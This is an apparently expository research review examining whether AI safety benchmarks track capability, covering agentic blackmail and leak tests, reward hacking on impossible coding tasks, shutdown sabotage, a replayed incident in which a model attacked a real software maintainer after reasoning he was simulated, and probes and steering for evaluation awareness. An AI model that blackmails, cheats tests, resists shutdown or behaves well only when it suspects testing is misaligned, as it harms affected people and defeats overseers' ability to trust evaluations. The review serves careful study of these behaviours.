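Desai and colleagues found that format often predicted similarity between benchmarks better than subject did. For the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tried to predict the correlation between each pair from whether the two tests shared a subject label and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, written answers matched to a key, and written answers scored by an AI judge), the coefficient was 0.28 for format and 0.14 for label. When they distinguished only between tests with and without an AI judge, the coefficient for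 format rose to 0.53 and the coefficient for label fell to −0.06.

This looks like a large method effect, but the second comparison cannot separate format from subject very well, because all but one of the refusal tests used AI judges and no other tests did. The tests without judges were almost all capability tests, which would correlate with each other anyway if they share a general ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor from their discriminant analyses, and they suggest subtracting the first principal component from every benchmark and repeating the analyses.

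SG-Bench has a multiple-choice version, in which the model picks between two responses, and a jailbreak version, in which it writes its own. In the rankings, the multiple-choice version was the one refusal test that grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests. It correlated at about 0.5 with LSAT questions, which test analytical reasoning for law school admission. But in the question-level analysis, separate traits described SG-Bench and the LSAT noticeably better than a single trait did (a gain of 0.030), so the two tests are not interchangeable.

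On bias tests, scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated more strongly than scores from different benchmarks for the same group, by an average of 0.72. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as distinct properties, BBQ's gender score should instead correlate more strongly with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's own race score. Differences in format might explain the result, but each benchmark also defines bias differently.

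The results do not seem to come from quirks of the Qwen judge. When Desai and colleagues replaced it with a Llama judge on four benchmarks, all of their main findings held, and the difference between the format and label coefficients stayed at 0.58. Both judges could still favor the same style of answer, so this does not rule out an effect of AI judging in general.

### Is the correlation a fact about the benchmark?

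A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that a correlation across models describes how AI has developed so far and may reveal little about the benchmark. For example, release date could be a confounder because newer models tend to have had more safety training.

One author agreed that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal link. They depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical first step towards learning which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made the most sense within one class of models, or even one family.

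Comparing base and chat models shows that the objection is right about some benchmarks. On the jailbreak test, the correlation was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models. On the cyberattack test, it was −0.20 for base models and +0.40 for chat models. Both groups answered the same questions, so these correlations depend on how developers train their models. The correlations for sycophancy and hazardous biology barely changed, which suggests that chat training at the time had little influence on them.

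The reply also leaves a gap in the argument for using these correlations to set research priorities. Anyone who decides that larger models will solve a problem is assuming that the correlation will hold for future models, which the author declined to claim. It is better to treat each correlation as a prediction to check on the next generation of models.

Ren and colleagues' panel of models would allow a partial check on the objection. It includes eight sizes of Qwen 1.5 chat model, which one developer released within a few months. If a safety score rises with size among those eight, differences between developers or years cannot be the reason. But eight models are only enough to detect a strong relationship, and a developer may still tune its small and large models differently.

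### Why a low correlation does not make a benchmark good

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to prioritise measures that do not correlate highly with scale. But a test can also correlate weakly with capability because it is a poor measure. If its reliability were only 0.2, random error alone would shrink a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.36, below the 0.40 threshold.

A test may instead measure something irrelevant. On Dyck, one of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues removed, Llama 2 70B produced no answers that the software could score. A ranking based on which models follow the answer format might be unrelated to capability, but it would be equally unrelated to safety.

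Two real effects can also cancel out. A more capable model may be better at both recognising a harmful request and carrying it out, which would leave its safety score unchanged. Agent-safety benchmarks are especially prone to this. Refusals can similarly make a knowledge test harder to interpret. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. If enough models refused like this, the correlation between capability and WMDP scores would weaken, even if those models knew more about the subject than any earlier ones.

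A new benchmark also needs evidence of convergent validity. Its scores should agree with another good measure of the same property, preferably in a different format, or change when researchers train a model to have more or less of that property. Weak agreement is not always a fault, because words like "bias" and "safety" cover several things, and two sound tests may each measure a different one. In that case, each test's creators need to specify which one they mean.

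A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, has one of the strongest capability correlations in the set, which is expected if models learn dangerous facts along with everything else. Researchers can use it to check whether a technique removes that knowledge while leaving other abilities intact.

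## Do more capable agents misbehave more?

Apollo Research found that more capable models scheme more often on average, but its tests do not separate skill from willingness. Of two studies that compared more models, one found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets, while the other found that they behaved better on nearly everything the researchers tested.

### One capability score, two outcomes

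Wang and colleagues gave models two agent tests. In τ²-bench, a model handles 40 retail customer-service tasks, and software checks whether it got the right result. In the misconduct test, a model makes 100 decisions in fictional scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone or leak information. Among the 20 models that took both tests, the capability score (an average of MMLU and GPQA) correlated at +0.60 with success at customer service and at −0.41 with avoiding misconduct. Among all 21 models that took the misconduct test, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding misconduct.

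This contrast tests a differential prediction. If newer and better-funded models simply do well on any test, both correlations should be positive. If capability instead makes agents better at reaching a goal by whatever means, the first should be positive and the second negative. The results fit the second pattern. The gap between the correlations is 1.00 (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48), and it stays between 0.90 and 1.16 whichever developer the researchers leave out.

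However, the contrast does not separate willingness from competence. A model that cannot follow the events in an office's emails will fail at both customer service and blackmail, so a competence confound predicts the same two signs. Wang and colleagues excluded one later model because its cut-off answers barely engaged with the scenarios, but this addresses only the crudest form of the problem. A better check would be a harmless task that takes as much planning as blackmail, which they did not run.

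The misconduct figure is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and the weaker figure from the 40-model panel, −0.16, has an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. Before collecting the last batch of models, the researchers predicted a value between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that would exclude −0.44. The value fell in the predicted range, but the interval included −0.44. They did not repeat the customer-service test on the new models, so we don't know whether the contrast would hold.

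Comparing models from the same developer makes a general effect of capability look less likely. The table shows how capability correlates with each kind of safety.

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
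| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

Each figure comes from only a few models, and Anthropic's models all score near the top. But if capability had a strong effect, most developers' figures should have had the same sign. Models with similar capability also behaved very differently. DeepSeek-V3 avoided misconduct in 19% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and o3-mini in 99%.

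Wang and colleagues warn repeatedly that their study has low statistical power. With 18 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. After they adjusted for capability, none of the safety benchmarks predicted success at customer service. They don't treat this as evidence of discriminant validity, because the study could easily have missed a real association.

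### A vanishing trade-off and a policy that always answers "unsafe"

On the first seven models, safety on AgentHarm appeared to trade off against recognising harmless records in R-Judge, which overcaution in some models could have explained. The trade-off vanished when the panel grew to 18 models. The correlation there was +0.02, though it ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer's models are left out. The correlation between MMLU and recognising harmless records was 0.85 on the first nine models, and it also fell well below that as the panel grew.

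A direct check for overcaution used XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. If models scored well on AgentHarm because they refuse everything, they should also have refused more of these harmless requests. The correlation was −0.01 across 17 models, which is evidence against this explanation but too imprecise to rule it out.

R-Judge also failed a simpler check. Its official score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that a model flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct). Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1, and its precision is the share of records that really are unsafe, π. Then

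F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini correctly identified 97% of the harmless records and scored only 0.70. A program that ignores the question has no ability or disposition, so its score comes entirely from the scoring rule. Balanced accuracy correctly gives it 0.5.

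### A panel that points the other way

*Pressure Reveals Character*, by Petrova and Burden, covered 37 behaviours, from sycophancy to accepting shutdown. Its general alignment factor correlated with capability at +0.72 across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many benchmarks. The 95% interval is roughly 0.40 to 0.89 if we treat the models as independent. Petrova and Burden ran this correlation to check whether their factor only measured capability, and concluded that the two share about half their variation.

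The paper does not correlate capability with alignment within each developer, but its published scores allow a rough comparison. Qwen's four models rank by size, from 3.77 out of 5 for the largest to 3.31 for the smallest. Google's two newer models scored higher than its two older ones. Mistral is an exception, since Mistral Large 3 scored lowest of all 24 models, below Mistral Small. Differences between developers therefore cannot explain the whole trend, though changes in a developer's safety training between releases still could.

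Differences in scoring may partly explain why one study found that more capable models behave worse and another found that they behave better. In the blackmail scenarios, a model that loses track of the task and does nothing counts as safe. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, an AI judge gives top marks only to responses that are both appropriate and helpful, so a clumsy answer loses marks even if the model did nothing wrong. Incompetence can therefore raise a model's safety score in the first test and lower it in the second, which could produce opposite correlations even if the models did not differ in disposition. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies also used different sets of models.

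The two studies also differ on whether good behaviour is a single trait. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that safety on AgentHarm predicted resistance to jailbreaks (+0.72) but hardly predicted avoiding blackmail and leaks (+0.13). Wang and colleagues used tests from different creators and in different formats, so a method effect is less likely than in Petrova and Burden's study, which used one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and one scale for everything. The human raters who checked that judge gave similar scores (a correlation of 0.84) but seldom identified the same faults.

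Only self-preservation had a negative relationship to the general factor. The paper's interpretation is that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But 5 is the best score for every behaviour, and even "strategic deception" has a strong positive relationship to the factor, so the negative sign means that better-aligned models did slightly worse on self-preservation. The relationship is probably noise, since the figure is only −0.11 and a correlation across 24 models has to reach about 0.40 to be significant.

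### The case for control conditions

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The early researchers watched their animals and wrote down the most impressive signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace instead recorded and counted what his chimp, Nim, did. He found that trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange.

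Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think many scheming studies use a poor null hypothesis. These studies typically report that models sometimes misbehave, which compares them with perfect behaviour, but models also make random mistakes. In one study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as an accident. But the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

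They also suggest a negative control. Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down, then report how often it picks the alarming option. Researchers could create a similar conflict about something harmless by telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. Confusion about which instruction matters more could affect the choice of dessert, but a wish to survive could not. If models waver just as often over dessert, the shutdown result mostly reflects confusion over conflicting instructions.

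Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of a claim should not change how we judge the evidence for it, so weak evidence of scheming should not count for more just because scheming could be catastrophic. They add that weak studies damage the credibility of the whole field. This seems right, and people can still take precautions on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues partly accept the objection that careful studies may arrive too late because models improve every few months. But many controls need only a different prompt, which takes much less time than building the original experiment.

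A third objection is that models that scheme only when told to may later scheme unprompted. The paper's answer is that nobody knows whether the tendency to scheme grows with the ability, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

### Does cheating rise with capability?

Experimental controls are easier to design for reward hacking than for scheming, because researchers can build tasks with no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by changing the automatic tests for coding problems to contradict the written task. For example, if a correct function returns 4, the altered test requires 5. Models were instructed to follow the written task, so they could pass only by cheating.

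On problems based on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the ordinary problems, cheated on 76% of one set of altered problems and 54% of another. But the comparison covered only eight models from three developers, and the trend did not hold within every developer's models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

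The design has a competence confound because cheating successfully also takes skill. A model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. But Zhong and colleagues varied the set-up in several ways that work as controls.

Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to nearly zero, as we would expect if models were passing by exploiting tests they could see. If some altered problems had been solvable by accident, models would have kept passing them.

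Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on simpler coding problems. The loosest prompt told models to follow the task and pass all the tests, and the strictest told them to stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from over 85% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. Success on the *unaltered* problems did not change significantly. The prompts therefore seem to have changed how often the models cheated without changing their coding ability, which is evidence that a correlation across models does not provide.

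Giving models the option to hand the problem to a human also reduced misbehavior. On one set of SWE-bench problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

The choice of prompt and problems affects which model looks worse. Under strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated far less than o3 on the simpler problems and slightly more on the SWE-bench problems. A study with only one prompt and one set of problems could therefore find that the more capable model cheats more, or that it cheats less.

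UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts at cheating, whether or not they work, which partly separates a model's tendency to cheat from its skill at cheating. An AI monitor read the records of models taking cybersecurity tests and flagged actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, but across developers, more capable models did not try more often. The institute thinks training matters more than raw capability. The monitor's counts are minimums, though, and it could miss a real upward trend if more capable models hide their cheating better.

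### Clearer instructions and shutdown

Resistance to shutdown can also look like a risk that grows with capability. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The models worked on simple problems in an environment with a shutdown mechanism, which some of them sabotaged to finish the task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials, but it treats most of the other models' results as evidence against widespread resistance.

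A model counted as resisting if it answered more questions after it should have been shut down. This again takes some skill, so a weaker model could try to resist, fail, and look obedient.

Palisade Research's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reports results for increasingly firm instructions, from a polite request to allow the shutdown to a statement that allowing it takes priority over every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and found that its resistance disappeared once the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority. The model's reasoning suggested that it had been trying to finish what it took to be its main task.

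Clear instructions should end the resistance if models resist because their instructions are ambiguous, but some resistance should remain if they have a strong drive to survive. Gemini's behaviour is consistent with ambiguity, but ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain the behaviour of the OpenAI models. A strong drive to finish the task could explain both why they resisted and why their resistance weakened.

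The test is not conclusive, because a model with a weak drive to survive might also obey a direct order. It would help to add a comparison in which the shutdown is announced after the model has finished its task. A survival drive would still give the model a reason to resist, but a drive to finish the task would not.

Models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it came in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. This is hard to explain by ambiguity alone, because if the priority of the instructions was unclear, models should, if anything, have given more weight to the system prompt.

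### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went outside the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and to pressure the project's maintainer. Cyber Daily reported that the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. The model was therefore in much the same position as a model taking ImpossibleBench, except that its actions could affect real people.

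Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. It may have made an honest mistake, or its reasoning may have been biased towards conclusions that let it continue. The two explanations predict different responses to evidence. An honestly mistaken model should stop once it has good evidence that the maintainer is real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into that summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

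With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 additions the model attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This result serves as a positive control because it shows that the model read the summary and could act on it. The model simply ignoring the additions therefore cannot explain the steady attack rate.

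The replay is strong evidence that an honest mistake does not fully explain Mythos 5's behavior, although everything took place in a simulation and the model may sometimes have suspected this. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models.

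They also checked whether poor reasoning could explain the false claims about the maintainer. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, such as inferring that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants. If the problem were lack of ability, weaker models should make more of these errors, and the errors should point in both directions. But Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. However, they knew the maintainer was real, which may have made bad arguments for the opposite conclusion easier to spot. Repeating the analysis with a target that really is simulated would help check this.

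The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
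| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |

GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than the less capable GPT-5.5, and Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Opus 4.8. But GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real test. Anthropic's later models hardly attacked. This may be because their training improved or because they more often suspected an alignment test.

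The reasons models give for not attacking matter as much as their attack rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had attack rates of 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. Järviniemi and colleagues think attacks may have risen with capability partly because more capable models can overcome more of these obstacles. Removing the obstacles from the simulation would test this explanation. If it is right, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 should attack much more often, while Opus 5.5's attack rate should hardly change.

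## Do larger models recognise tests more often?

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will get safety scores that are too high. If larger models are better at spotting tests, their scores will be inflated the most, and safety will seem to improve with capability. Researchers have used more controls to test whether this ability grows with model size than to test most other claims about capability.

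The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Researchers also count how often a model mentions being tested without being asked, although a model can notice a test and write nothing about it. If they can inspect the model's internal activity, they can use a **linear probe**. Most of the studies below follow the method of *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. The method has four steps:

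1. Run the model on 203 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggests a test and the other suggests real use.
2. At one layer, subtract the average activation for real use from the average for tests, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v.
3. For a new prompt, multiply each word's activation by v (a dot product) and average over the words. This is the prompt's score.
4. Repeat at every layer and keep the layer that best separates tests from real use.

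The usual measure of success is the AUROC, also called the AUC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### The power-law claim

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The paper claims that awareness follows a power law, which would mean

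|AUROC − 0.5| = a × (number of parameters)^b

It presents this as a way to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. But it shows a smoothed trend line without giving a or b. A law of this form also cannot hold indefinitely, because the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.5. And because it uses the distance from 0.5, a probe that consistently ranks real prompts above tests counts as evidence of awareness.

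The paper reports 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family: five sizes of Gemma 3, two Llama 3.1 models, two Phi-3 models and one GPT-OSS model. Most of the evidence for a trend shared by several families therefore comes from comparing models that different companies built in different ways.

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen from the main analysis because its results looked anomalous. They attributed the anomalies to Qwen models having seen benchmark questions in training. One anomaly was that awareness did not rise with size, and excluding a family partly because it contradicts the hypothesis makes the remaining trend look stronger than it is. The exclusion was also inconsistent, because the paper kept Gemma even though the best probe for Gemma 3 27B was at layer 3, close to layer 2 for Qwen 2.5 32B.

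The measure is fragile. In one of their own checks, changing only the template that marks the user's and the model's turns substantially changed the result for GPT-OSS 20B, although the model's size stayed the same.

### More sizes within each family

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to more model sizes in each family, including Qwen. It also asked the models whether each of the same 400 prompts came from a test.

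| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56% |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49% |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 48% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 59% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 62% |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 61% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 51% |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 52% |

Larger Gemma 2 models did worse on both measures, and Qwen's probe results went up and down with size. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between size and probe AUROC is −0.52, the opposite of the claimed trend, though with so few models the p-value is about 0.10. The two measures also show different trends within Qwen, where size correlates at −0.09 with the probe result and +0.60 with accuracy when asked.

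The best probe was near the end of the network in some smaller models and near the beginning in larger ones. Manek suggests that larger models may recognise the overall context early. For Qwen 2.5 14B, a difference in vocabulary between test and real prompts is a simpler explanation. Its best probe was apparently at the first of 48 layers, and Manek measured the activations entering each layer. At that point the model has only looked up a stored list of numbers for each word, without relating the words to one another. A probe that averages those lists is a weighted word count, and it still reached 0.754. The test and real prompts in this dataset must therefore differ in vocabulary, and a probe can detect this difference whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

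Manek checked in two ways whether the models had seen the test prompts in training, known as contamination. First, he gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 prompts and compared its continuation with the missing 40%. A model that had memorised the prompts should have reproduced much of the original wording. Overlap scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were only 0.11 to 0.16, and Qwen's were similar to the other families'. Gemma 2 2B, the most accurate model when asked, had the lowest overlap.

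The other check used perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Memorised prompts should have lower perplexity than similar prompts from elsewhere in the dataset. For every model, the test prompts had higher perplexity, 1.2 to 6.3 times as high.

These results weaken the reason for excluding Qwen but are not conclusive. The comparison prompts overlapped with the test prompts, and a ratio as high as 6.3 suggests the two sets were not well matched. Neither check had a positive control, such as a model deliberately trained on the prompts, and neither could detect a model that had learned about AI testing in general from papers and online discussions.

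### Size or instruction tuning?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covered 37 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models classified 500 chat transcripts. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 0.13 over the whole range of sizes. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. At 0.07 per tenfold increase, a model would need over 200 times as many parameters to gain 0.17. Turning on a model's reasoning mode made almost no difference.

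However, instruction tuning also teaches models to answer questions. A base model may carry the same information but be unable to use it in a reply, which would be a competence confound. The two explanations predict different results from probes, because a probe does not require an answer. In Nayan and colleagues' probe results, the instruction-tuned model had a lower AUROC than its base model in seven of 11 pairs. This favours the competence explanation, though probe results are noisy and depend heavily on the choice of layer. For example, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.86 at its best layer but averaged 0.56 across layers.

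Their probe results also cast some doubt on the drop of about 0.10 that Manek found between the 2B and 9B sizes of Gemma 2. Their scores nearly match Manek's for both Llama 3.2 models, but rise slightly from 0.69 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.71 for the 9B version. The safest reading of both studies is that the probe results show no common trend, not that larger models are less aware.

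### Identical harmless prompts

Nayan and colleagues also tested whether signs of a test change how models behave. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added statement about the situation. To estimate how much results vary by chance, they ran 120 harmless prompts twice with identical wording, so any difference between the runs had to come from randomness in the models, the software or the grading. The largest difference was 0.83 percentage points, or one prompt in 120.

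Random variation therefore cannot easily explain the effects of the added statements, some of which changed a model's compliance by more than 30 points. But models probably answer nearly all harmless prompts, so their compliance on those prompts would vary little anyway. Repeating the harmful requests would have been a stricter control.

This control also cannot show that awareness of a test caused the changes. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt included a warning that a grader would assess the answer, as we would expect if models behave better when tested. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt included a statement that the situation was real. If models were only hiding bad behaviour from testers, that statement should have raised compliance. Both results would be explained if the warning and the statement each acted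 as a general reminder that the answer matters.

### Crossing format with purpose

Most benchmark questions have a fixed layout, unlike most real requests, so a probe or a model can tell them apart by format alone. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose with a two-by-two design. She rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a test called MuTual as test prompts that look like chat. The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

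| Prompt | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Test | Chat | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Real use | Chat | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe, trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and user requests, relied almost entirely on format. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was not detecting formality. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the two training sets. Neither probe classified any prompt from two collections of harmful requests as a test, although researchers use those collections to test safety.

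The last column could mean that the model represents purpose, or that the second probe learned to recognise MuTual, since its training data included MuTual lines. Nothing about the first line of a conversation shows that it comes from a test. Testing the probe on a source it had never seen would separate the two explanations. The results for the rewritten requests are similarly ambiguous. A person shown a multiple-choice question would also guess that it was a test, so a model that makes the same guess may still understand its situation.

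Nayan and colleagues gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 models and asked the models to classify them. A model that relies only on format scores 0.5 if the four groups are equal in size. This is because, when a random test prompt is compared with a random real prompt, only the test prompt has the benchmark format in a quarter of comparisons, only the real prompt has it in another quarter, and the rest are ties.

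Several models that had done well on the chat transcripts fell to about this level. Gemma 2 9B Instruct went from 0.676 to 0.508, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491, and Qwen3 8B without reasoning from 0.675 to 0.459. The best result was 0.622, from Gemma 3 1B Instruct, one of the smallest models. Across models, the correlation between scores on the two tasks was −0.18, not significantly different from zero. The rise of 0.07 per tenfold increase in size may therefore largely reflect better recognition of benchmark formats.

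The paper argues that the models contain a signal that does not depend on prompt format. When the researchers altered the prompts in Manek's dataset, Gemma 2 9B Instruct's accuracy fell from 58% to 34%, but a trained probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But these alterations added the same text to every prompt and left the original wording in place, so a probe that relied on that wording would also have kept a high AUROC.

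Campbell and Fiske's first criterion requires different measures of evaluation awareness to agree. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures from their experiments, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Models that classified transcripts better changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79). Adjusting for model size hardly weakened this correlation, but it could still reflect how thoroughly developers trained their models.

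### Random steering directions

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, researchers try steering, which means adding the direction v to the model's activations as it runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Adding any direction might disrupt the model, so the control is a random direction added at the same layers with the same strength.

Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards "test" at three layers. Its AUROC on the transcripts fell from 0.676 to 0.552 because it began calling nearly everything a test. With the random direction, the AUROC was 0.685. Steering towards "test" also raised compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 points, whereas the random direction lowered it by 2.5. General disruption does not explain these results. The rise in compliance is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave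 better when they think someone is testing them.

The control worked less well for steering towards "real use". That steering lowered the AUROC to 0.601, but steering along the random direction lowered it almost as much, to 0.608. The paper's statement that random directions reproduced none of the effects is therefore too strong.

Random directions may also be too easy a control. AISI steered GLM-5, a much larger open-weight model, in a scenario meant to elicit blackmail. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that a direction contrasting putting a book on the top shelf with putting it on the bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as one contrasting tests with real use. A direction taken from two real sentences probably affects more of the representations a model uses than a random one does. Researchers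 who find that steering along a direction changes behaviour therefore need to compare that direction with several unrelated but meaningful ones.

### What about frontier models?

The controlled studies cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the power-law paper covers models of up to 70 billion. Their AUROCs provide little evidence about the strongest current models, which may recognise a test from its content even when its format contains no clues. But the alternative explanations apply to models of any size.

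In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026 to classify transcripts as tests or not. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. This is evidence that newer frontier models are better at recognising tests when asked. It is not evidence that size is the reason, because these companies do not publish their models' sizes and changed much else between releases.

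Li and colleagues did partly control for one confounder, the model that wrote the replies in the real transcripts. Six models each judged transcripts from all six. The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in judgements, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The researchers then kept only the user's first message and had each judge write its own reply. The messages originally sent to Opus 4.5 now looked the most like tests, so its writing style had been hiding a difference in the requests. They developed a partial correction, but the range of 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected. They also did not vary format independently of purpose, so format could still account for some of the models' success.

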